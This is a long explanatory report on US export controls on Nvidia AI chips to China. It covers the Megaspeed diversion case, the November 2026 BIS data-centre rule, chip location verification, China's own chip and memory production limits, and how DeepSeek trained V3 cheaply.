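Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Between 2023 and November 2025 it reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more. It was formally a Singaporean company, but Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. *New York Times* reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and heard that most of the directors were in China.

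US officials also suspect that Megaspeed sent some of its chips to China, which Megaspeed categorically denies. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of its chips. That is more than the roughly 40,000 H200s that Grunewald estimates have entered mainland China under the new licences. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Nvidia told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

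Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that smuggling was a problem, and in May 2025 he said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

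Huang testified that he first learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips, so he knew of it when he issued his denial in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list the following month. An investigation isn't proof of diversion, but it might have been prudent for Huang to mention it.

In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he says he believes that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting" them, and that he did not believe Megaspeed was doing so. Both claims concern what Nvidia believed rather than where the chips went, so they could be true even if the estimates above are right. Two days earlier, House investigators had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). By the committees' count, he answered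 "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026).

In October 2025, the New York Times reported that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Singapore police were also investigating the company. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted, and Megaspeed said it complied with the law.

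Later that month, Bloomberg reported that restricted Nvidia chips had been installed at a Chinese data centre linked to the same executive, and traced one rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte (Bonifacic, 2026, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*). Gigabyte replied that it had shipped the rack to Malaysia in late 2025 as a licensed sample (Voltgrid News, 2026, *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample*). Nobody has confirmed how the rack got from there to Shanghai, but if Gigabyte is right, the licence for the shipment to Malaysia did not prevent the rack from being moved on to China.

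### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released the rule in mid-November 2026, days after Huang's departure, and it took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) wrote in its announcement that the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments.

The central provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24, which BIS calls an end-use control because it depends on what the buyer will do with the chips. A seller anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in one of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller can't avoid the rule by declining to ask.

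BIS sets "significant" at more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of arithmetic speed in the earlier rules, added up over all the chips involved. Dividing by the TPP of one chip turns this into hardware:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 330 |
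| B300 | 60,000 | about 200 |

Nvidia sells the B300 in racks of 72, such as the one in Shanghai, so two racks fall below the threshold and three exceed it. The threshold is low by the industry's standards. A training run of 10^25 operations, which was large in 2024, would take 760 H100s more than a year. Small customers can keep renting, but no Chinese company could train a frontier model below the limit in a reasonable time.

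To stop operators from avoiding the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings, BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", meaning sites whose operators network them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. The definition covers more than training, so an operator that serves a chatbot's users from three cities and shifts traffic between them may well have to count all three. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the chips that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest.

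The headquarters test applies to a data centre's customers and, like BIS's statement of May 2026 on buyers, is based on the ultimate parent. A test of buyers alone might not have caught Megaspeed, which was nominally Singaporean, but the new rule would cover it because its customers were Chinese.

The control also applies after the first sale. If a data centre starts with European customers and later wants to serve Chinese ones above the threshold, further transfers of its chips can need a licence, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. BIS makes an exception for recommendation systems, which choose the products and videos that shops and social media companies show their users.

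Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". BIS can't take back installed chips, so it relies on the operators' need for the next generation of chips.

The rule also requires sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the final customers are. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that all five present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. BIS has not set out the evidence for each country (Bureaucracy Times, *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain*, 2026). Governments that tolerate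 evasion could face import restrictions or new licence rules, as Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

Buyers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States are exempt from this second part, as long as someone files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its data centres in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption makes some sense for security, since Washington can supervise American firms more easily, but it also gives those firms a commercial advantage.

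The third part concerns foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, and the firms that package the chips. Since January 2025 they have had to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. This makes it harder for a restricted company to order chips through a front company. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption when BIS has not approved or authorised the designer, and which ones are available depends on where the designer or its parent company is. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, the rule will probably make it harder for Chinese designers to work with TSMC.

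The rule's one large omission is that it does not stop Chinese companies from renting chips inside the United States, because supplying a data centre there isn't an export. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may even build its own data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, warned in May that restricting only foreign rentals would push Chinese firms to rent in the United States. It favoured the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS authority over both kinds of rental and let it require cloud companies to verify their users. The only apparent reason to treat a chip rented in Johor as a threat to national security, but not the same chip in Virginia, is that US authorities can watch the one in Virginia more closely.

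### Who wrote the rule, and who will enforce it

BIS normally drafts chip rules and sends them to other departments for comment, but it announced that this one was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that his department and others had pushed for action on Megaspeed for months while Commerce obstructed it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the arrangement was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". Commerce may have meant the wording as a disclaimer. In any case, BIS must now interpret a rule it did not write and decide on licences under it.

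BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as the main points to contest. Finding out who ultimately owns each customer, and who uses the chips when a customer rents them out again, is also a burden. Huang objects more broadly, arguing that loose controls let American companies compete abroad and hold off Chinese rivals. He had pressed this argument on Trump before the scandal.

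The rule abruptly began cutting off supply before BIS had enforced anything, because large companies don't want to test what "knowledge" means during a congressional investigation. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks put loans on hold, according to Nanos and colleagues.

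That caution may fade, and much will then depend on BIS's own capacity. BIS is a small bureau, and in 2025 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. The Megaspeed case is discouraging too, because the government asked Nvidia, which had sold the chips, to count them. The new rule adds a harder job, because an inspector can see a rack of servers but can't tell by looking who is using it.

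### Checking where the chips are

Nvidia has promised to do more itself to prevent smuggling. Huang told the Senate that the company had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had set up a committee on national security and export controls. Nvidia has also deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. Huang added that no company could stop smuggling alone. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) goes further and calls on chip producers to verify that their products reach only authorised buyers.

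The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in 2025, would turn part of this into law. It would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location, and would require sellers to tell BIS if they learned that chips had been diverted.

The best-known method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server were in Singapore, a chip just across the strait in Malaysia could reply in a few milliseconds, while a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 25, and longer over real cables.

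This would be cheap compared with sending inspectors, and it would need only a rough location, since the question is usually whether a chip is in Malaysia or in China. It could also have settled the argument over Megaspeed's 50,000 chips by showing whether they were in Southeast Asia.

This approach faces serious objections. A fast reply shows that a chip is nearby, but a slow or missing reply proves little, because networks get congested, chips break and some operators keep their systems offline for security. BIS would still have to investigate the chips that don't reply. A skilled smuggler might also extract a chip's key and use it to make another device reply in the chip's place. Chips already in China may never be covered. Nvidia might be able to add the function through a software update, but the chips' owners would have good reason to refuse it.

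Nvidia has also argued that hidden controls in chips would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit and damage trust in American technology. This is a strong argument against a remote "kill switch" but a weaker one against a chip that only answers a timed message. Foreign customers may not care about the difference, though, and Chinese officials have already accused Nvidia of building in back doors.

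Even a perfect location-verification system would address only smuggling. It would correctly show that a chip Alibaba rents in Malaysia is in Malaysia. Policing rental requires checking customers, and the cloud companies that would do this earn their money from those customers.

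## China's limits on Nvidia purchases and its own chip production

Since July 2025, Beijing has often been a bigger obstacle than Washington to selling Nvidia's permitted chips in mainland China. The Chinese government has published little about its limits. Most accounts come from reporters' unnamed sources and leave basic details unclear, such as which projects the limits cover.

### The H20 inquiry and the advice not to buy

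One of the few published steps came on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government told Nvidia that H20 sales could resume. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 and provide supporting documents, according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator said that US lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It cited the Cybersecurity Law as its authority, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

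The statement identified no actual flaw in the H20. The lawmakers had proposed a requirement for future exports, and a company can have a technology without putting it in a particular chip. Nvidia replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips contain none of these and never should. Outsiders can't fully verify this because they can't inspect the whole design. Still, Beijing's suspicion is no stranger than Washington's suspicion of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which US officials acted on without publishing proof of a back door.

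The Chinese government's advice to companies to stop buying Nvidia chips is known only from press reports. *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (Bloomberg Government, August 2025) reported that authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging use of the H20. The notices discouraged it most strongly for government and national security work, including work by private companies. In September, the *Financial Times* reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for China. Nvidia's tiny H20 revenue that autumn is consistent with these reports.

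Beijing had reasons besides security to limit purchases of Nvidia's H20. Washington had cut off the chip in April and restored it in July, so companies that relied on it could lose their supply again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which Chinese officials reportedly found insulting. Limiting purchases could also shift sales to Huawei.

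That last motive is clearest in the rules for data centres. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new projects with any state funding had to use only domestic AI chips. Under the reported guidance, projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on the others case by case (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). Reuters's two sources did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide. If it did, it would cover most of the market, because most Chinese data centres have received some state money. Local governments also reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips, which compensates operators for the extra power those chips need.

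### The H200: two governments, two licences

Chinese customs officers reportedly began turning away Nvidia's H200 chips in January 2026, the same week that BIS opened the way for sales. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that by July, Beijing was planning to let selected companies buy a limited number. Buyers would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. The total might stay below 200,000, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). Analysts told Feng that the government wanted to ease a shortage of training chips while domestic manufacturers caught up.

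According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), a Chinese company therefore needed an American export licence and, in practice, a Chinese import licence, which officials also granted case by case. The Chinese licence was much harder to get. Washington had cleared companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, but by mid-August ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent had each received only about 10,000 on the mainland. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) adds that Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland and told them they could use Hong Kong, which has its own customs system.

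In November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, citing two unnamed sources (carried in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. With their servers and cooling, that many chips would need more than 800 megawatts.

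The figure of 600,000 stockpiled chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the reported price of about $27,000 each, that is about 90,000 chips, while 600,000 would be worth about $16 billion. Deliveries before July were negligible. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stockpiled chips as sales or the count is too high.

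On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped these shipments. She gave no reason and did not say whether they would resume. Beijing's limits could explain the halt on their own, but the announcement also came days after the resignation of Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales.

### Design and manufacture

Beijing can do without Nvidia's chips only if Chinese companies can make enough of their own. Designing them is the smallest obstacle. Huawei sells the Ascend line, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. Cambricon, a listed chip designer, and Alibaba's chip unit have competing products, as do start-ups such as MetaX, Moore Threads and Enflame. Free Malaysia Today reports that some of these chips already rival some of Nvidia's, but that developers are used to Nvidia's software and have been reluctant to switch.

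Manufacture is harder. Most of these designers depend on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. A standard formula gives the finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

Half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can collect, and k depends on the process but can't go below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35, so their smallest half-pitch is about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so even with an aperture of only 0.33, the smallest half-pitch is about 10 nanometres.

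SMIC gets around the 36-nanometre limit by splitting a fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing or etching them in turn. It has made "7-nanometre"-class chips this way for years, and in late 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that SMIC had produced a somewhat denser version for a Huawei phone. But the extra steps take machine time, and each step has to line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres. Errors lower the yield, the share of chips that work.

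Defects reduce yield most for large chips, such as those used for AI. In the simplest model of random defects, yield is e^(−area × defect density). In early 2025 the *Financial Times* reported a yield of close to 40 per cent for Huawei's Ascend 910C, up from about 20 per cent a year before. Each 910C contains two dies, reportedly about 6.7 square centimetres each. If the 40 per cent refers to single dies, it implies about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. On the same production line, a one-square-centimetre phone chip would have a yield of 87 per cent. This helps explain how Huawei could sell millions of phones with SMIC's chips while its AI chips stayed scarce. Cambricon's yield was reportedly still around 20 per cent in late 2025.

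Poor yields make the chips expensive, but they probably don't set the limit on Huawei's output. A standard wafer has room for about 80 dies of this size, and at a 40 per cent yield about 32 work. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, which would take about 50,000 wafers, or 4,200 a month. Outside estimates put SMIC's advanced capacity in the tens of thousands of wafers a month. Phone chips and other companies' designs also need that capacity, but Huawei has priority for much of it.

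### Memory, the narrowest point

Each 910C also needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers make each stack by thinning memory chips, piling them up and connecting them through thousands of tiny vertical holes. One bad layer can ruin the stack, so if each of eight layers is added successfully 98 per cent of the time, only 85 per cent of the stacks work.

Chinese companies could buy HBM stacks from South Korea until the controls of December 2024, and they bought many. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that Huawei had access to about 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and would use up most of them by the end of the year. CXMT, China's leading maker of ordinary computer memory, was starting to produce HBM, and SemiAnalysis expected it to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Huawei reportedly planned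 to make enough dies for about 800,000. On these figures, memory is the tightest constraint on production, and better yields at SMIC would mostly produce dies with no memory to go with them.

Huawei has tried to avoid the shortage by developing two types of HBM. The cheaper type goes into the Ascend 950PR, designed mainly for reading prompts and for recommendation systems, which can run on slower memory. The faster type is for the 950DT, intended for generating text and for training. Both types still have to be manufactured, and Huawei did not name the manufacturer when it announced them.

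Evidence from 2026 suggests that the shortage persists. Chinese companies raised the prices of new AI chips by as much as 50 per cent in two months, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), which attributes the rise to soaring memory prices from the world's big producers. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that it could not keep up with demand. At the same event, Huawei moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. The chip will have 288 gigabytes of memory running at 9.6 terabytes a second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), which would be twice the H200's memory speed. If Huawei can ship it in quantity, Chinese memory has improved a great deal, but an announcement gives no production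 figures.

After the memory is made, workers package the chip by joining the dies and memory stacks on a densely wired base. A mistake here can waste two good dies and eight scarce stacks. But China has a large packaging industry, and analysts seldom treat this step as the main constraint.

### How the chips compare

The table uses the companies' published figures where they exist. Power figures include each chip's share of the server or rack, except for the 950PR's, which is the reported power of a single card. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, its current generation, in racks of 72.

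| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Power (kilowatts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 910C | 1,500 | 12,000 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 8,000 | 1.6 | 0.6 (card only) |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 8,000 | 4.0 | No comparable figure |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,980 | 15,800 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 | 140,000 | 22 | 2.6 to 3.2 |

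The 910C is close to the 2024 H200, with about three-quarters of its arithmetic speed and two-thirds of its memory speed. The 950 is newer, but its total processing performance is a third lower than the 910C's. It has faster links, and it supports compact 8-bit and 4-bit number formats that suit modern models. Rubin is more than 17 times as fast as the 950 at 8-bit arithmetic and has over five times the memory speed of the better version of the 950. It also does at least five times as much 8-bit arithmetic per unit of electricity as the 910C.

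Huawei compensates for its slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, links 384 910Cs with optical cables so that they can work almost as one machine. SemiAnalysis calculated that it had about 1.7 times the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best rack at the time, which held 72 chips, but drew nearly four times the power. The higher power use is a reasonable tradeoff in China, which has been adding generating capacity much faster than the United States. Connecting many chips also works for some training. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reports, citing a post by the Shenzhen government, that a team that included Huawei used at least 1,000 910Cs to refine an existing DeepSeek model.

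However, the number of chips Huawei can make still limits the systems it can build. Its next system, the Atlas 950, is designed for up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. Based on the figures in the table, at full size it would have the 8-bit speed of fewer than 500 Rubins, or about six and a half of Nvidia's racks. Peddie reports that Huawei has announced an architecture for a million processors. Filling one such system could take more than a year of Huawei's chip output.

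### How many chips China makes

Estimates of that output differ, partly because they measure different things. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress an estimate in June 2025, and SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg each published one that September. In a December 2025 essay arguing for keeping the controls, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations compared Huawei's total computing power with Nvidia's.

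| Source | 2025 | 2026 | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kessler | At most 200,000 Huawei AI chips | None given | US government assessment, with no published working |
| SemiAnalysis | About 800,000 Ascend chips | Memory from CXMT for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs | Counts stocks and production of dies and memory |
| Bloomberg | About 300,000 910Cs | About 600,000 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line | Unnamed people who knew Huawei's plans |
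| McGuire | 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power | 4 per cent | Multiplies expected output by each chip's published speed |

Much of the gap between Kessler's and SemiAnalysis's figures probably comes from dies made by TSMC rather than SMIC. SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei got about 2.9 million dies from TSMC through an intermediary before TSMC cut off the supply in late 2024. In 2025 TechInsights found TSMC silicon and Korean memory in 910Cs. A large part of what looked like Chinese production that year therefore came from a stockpile that Huawei can't replace. Kessler's figure may be a better guide to what China could then make on its own.

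Nvidia's accounts allow a rough check on McGuire's percentages. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026. If each $50,000 paid for one B300, the leading chip before Rubin, and its share of the rack and network, Nvidia sold about 2.2 million B300s that quarter, equivalent to about 5.4 million H100s. If Huawei made 1.6 million dies in a year and found memory for all of them, it would have 800,000 910Cs, equivalent to about 600,000 H100s. That is around 3 per cent of Nvidia's annual sales at that quarter's rate, or about 1 per cent if Huawei had only CXMT's memory.

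Cambricon reportedly aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026. It and the smaller designers would raise the Chinese total, but they need much the same wafers and memory. Forecasts that sound more impressive usually measure something other than output, such as market share. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports one such forecast from analysts. Chinese companies could reach that share without making many more chips, simply because Beijing had kept Nvidia out.

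### Chipmaking equipment and the allies

The shortages of good dies and of memory both result from China's limited access to chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. In 2023 it also began requiring licences for the more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, and Japan did the same for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. The US rules cover more equipment, including many of the American tools that etch the holes in memory stacks and deposit metal in them.

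Dutch and Japanese export rules still allow Chinese chip factories to grow. Neither country has fully matched the American limits on supplying particular Chinese companies or on servicing machines already in China. Older deep ultraviolet machines are also easier to buy, and a factory can use them to make advanced chips if it accepts more production steps and lower yields. A US House committee found in October 2025 that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would press US allies to adopt the American limits. The Netherlands and Japan have commercial reasons to resist, since China has been among the largest markets for the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

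China is also trying to build its own lithography machines. SMIC was testing a Chinese deep ultraviolet machine in 2025, according to the *Financial Times*. That December, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. On either timeline, SMIC will still need repeated exposures to make the Ascend chips that Huawei has planned for the next two years.

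### Did the controls create a protected market?

Huang has long argued that the controls hand China's market to Huawei. In April 2026 he called conceding that market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia says its share of China's AI chip market fell from 95 per cent in 2022 to zero in 2025. *China’s AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, likewise argues that US policy spurred Chinese investment and innovation instead of holding the industry back.

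Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway. The state set up its main chip investment fund in 2014, the same year as its plan for the industry, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. Events since 2025 strengthen their case, because Beijing turned away most of the H20 and then H200 chips that Washington offered, so relaxing the controls did not win back the market.

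Despite official plans, nearly all Chinese companies chose Nvidia over Huawei in 2022, when they could buy from either. The controls gave them a commercial reason to try Huawei's chips, and Beijing would have found it much harder to make them use Chinese chips while Nvidia's best were freely on sale. The controls probably sped up the shift to Chinese chips, even if Beijing now keeps it going.

Keeping Nvidia out of China does little to raise Huawei's output in the near term, because Huawei has been short of chips to sell. It mostly means higher prices and less compute for Chinese developers. If the report of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is right, Beijing was leaving chips in storage with about as much total computing speed as Huawei hoped to produce in 2026. The benefit comes later, as guaranteed sales pay for new factories and give Chinese toolmakers and memory firms customers to learn from.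 Beijing reportedly protects those toolmakers too, by requiring chipmakers that add capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers.

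## How DeepSeek builds capable models at low cost

Chinese developers who cannot buy enough good chips have a strong reason to get more out of each one. The best-known example is DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company founded by the investor Liang Wenfeng in 2023. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s before the United States restricted them, and it paid for DeepSeek's early research. DeepSeek releases its models' parameters and detailed papers, so outsiders know more about its methods than about those of most American rivals.

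DeepSeek became famous for V3, a model it released in December 2024 and says it trained for under $6 million. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes techniques that reduce the arithmetic, memory and time required. The company has developed most of them further in later models.

### Saving arithmetic: mixture-of-experts

A conventional model uses all its parameters to process each token. V3 has a design called mixture-of-experts, which divides the largest part of most layers into 256 small networks called experts. For each token, a router scores these experts and selects the top eight. Another expert, separate from the 256, processes every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or 5.5 per cent, for any one token. At two operations per parameter, that is about 74 billion operations per token, compared with 1.3 trillion if it used them all.

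The other parameters still help because different tokens use different experts, so the model can hold more knowledge than one with 37 billion parameters in total. But at one byte each, V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than the eight 80-gigabyte chips in a standard server can hold.

The design also wastes time if the router keeps choosing the same few experts, because the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead slightly adjusts each expert's score after each training step, lowering it for overused experts and raising it for underused ones. The adjustment affects only which experts the router chooses.

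### Saving memory: a smaller stored context

When a model reads or writes a token, its attention mechanism compares that token with earlier ones to find which are relevant. To avoid repeating work, the chip stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, used for the comparison, and a value, which holds the content. These lists make up the KV cache, which is kept in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the component that Chinese chipmakers find hardest to get.

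V3 has 128 attention "heads", which make separate comparisons. In the original design, each head would store a key and a value of 128 numbers each, for a total of 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek's latent attention stores one compressed list of 512 numbers, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values, plus 64 numbers that record position. That makes 576 numbers, 57 times fewer. Each token takes up about 70 kilobytes across 61 layers, at two bytes per number, instead of 4 megabytes. A conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 400.

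This comparison overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because few large models still used the original design by 2024. In Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, groups of attention heads share keys and values, and the cache takes about 516 kilobytes per token. V3's cache is about a seventh of that size. The smaller cache also speeds up generation, because the chip has less data to fetch for each new token.

V3 also generates more text for each fetch of its parameters. DeepSeek trained it to predict the token after next as well as the next one. When generating text, it can draft that extra token and check it during the following step. DeepSeek found that 85 to 90 per cent of the drafts were right, which made generation about 1.8 times as fast.

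### Saving time: short numbers and busy links

Most developers trained models with 16-bit numbers in 2024, but DeepSeek did most of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. On Nvidia's H800, this doubles the theoretical speed and halves the memory needed for many stored values. The gain doesn't affect how the chip measures against the US limits, because its total processing performance (TPP) is the same for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers.

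An 8-bit number covers only a narrow range, so before converting a group of numbers, the software scales them so that the largest just fits. If the largest is 10,000, everything below about 0.02 rounds to zero. DeepSeek reduces this loss by scaling numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for the values passing through the model, so that an extreme number affects only its own group. The H800 also adds up 8-bit products imprecisely, with errors of nearly 2 per cent in one test, so DeepSeek moves the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. In trial runs on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the error with 16-bit numbers.

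Mixture-of-experts models create a lot of traffic between chips, because each token travels to the chips that hold its experts and back. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so communication would have added about as much time as calculation. Its DualPipe method splits the work into small pieces and sends the data for one piece while the chip calculates another. This requires 20 of the H800's 132 processing units to handle traffic instead of arithmetic.

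DeepSeek also designed its data traffic around the H800's links, which Nvidia had slowed to meet the first US rule. Each chip could send about 50 gigabytes a second to other servers and 160 to chips in its own server. DeepSeek therefore sent each token to at most four servers, so that it crossed the slower link once per server and reached its experts there over the faster one. It also avoided splitting individual large matrix multiplications across chips, a common method that needs very fast links inside the server. But the slower link, between servers, was about as fast as the one American companies typically used with their H100s, and much of this engineering would have helped on unrestricted chips as well.

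### What the $5.6 million bought

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips in three stages. The main training, on 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips. Adapting the model to longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and the final tuning took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total of 2.788 million chip-hours would cost $5.576 million.

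A rough calculation supports these numbers, which some people doubted. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For V3, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Dividing by 2.664 million chip-hours gives about 340 trillion operations a second per chip. That is 35 per cent of the H800's 16-bit peak and 17 per cent of its 8-bit peak, which competent engineers can achieve.

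*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 405B performed no better than V3, though it took 30.84 million hours on H100s, 11 times as many. Llama is a conventional model that uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, and Meta put its training at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, between 11 and 12 times V3's figure. The two companies therefore got about the same amount of arithmetic out of each chip-hour. Nearly all of V3's advantage came from needing less arithmetic, and the 8-bit numbers and the overlapping presumably made up for the heavier traffic.

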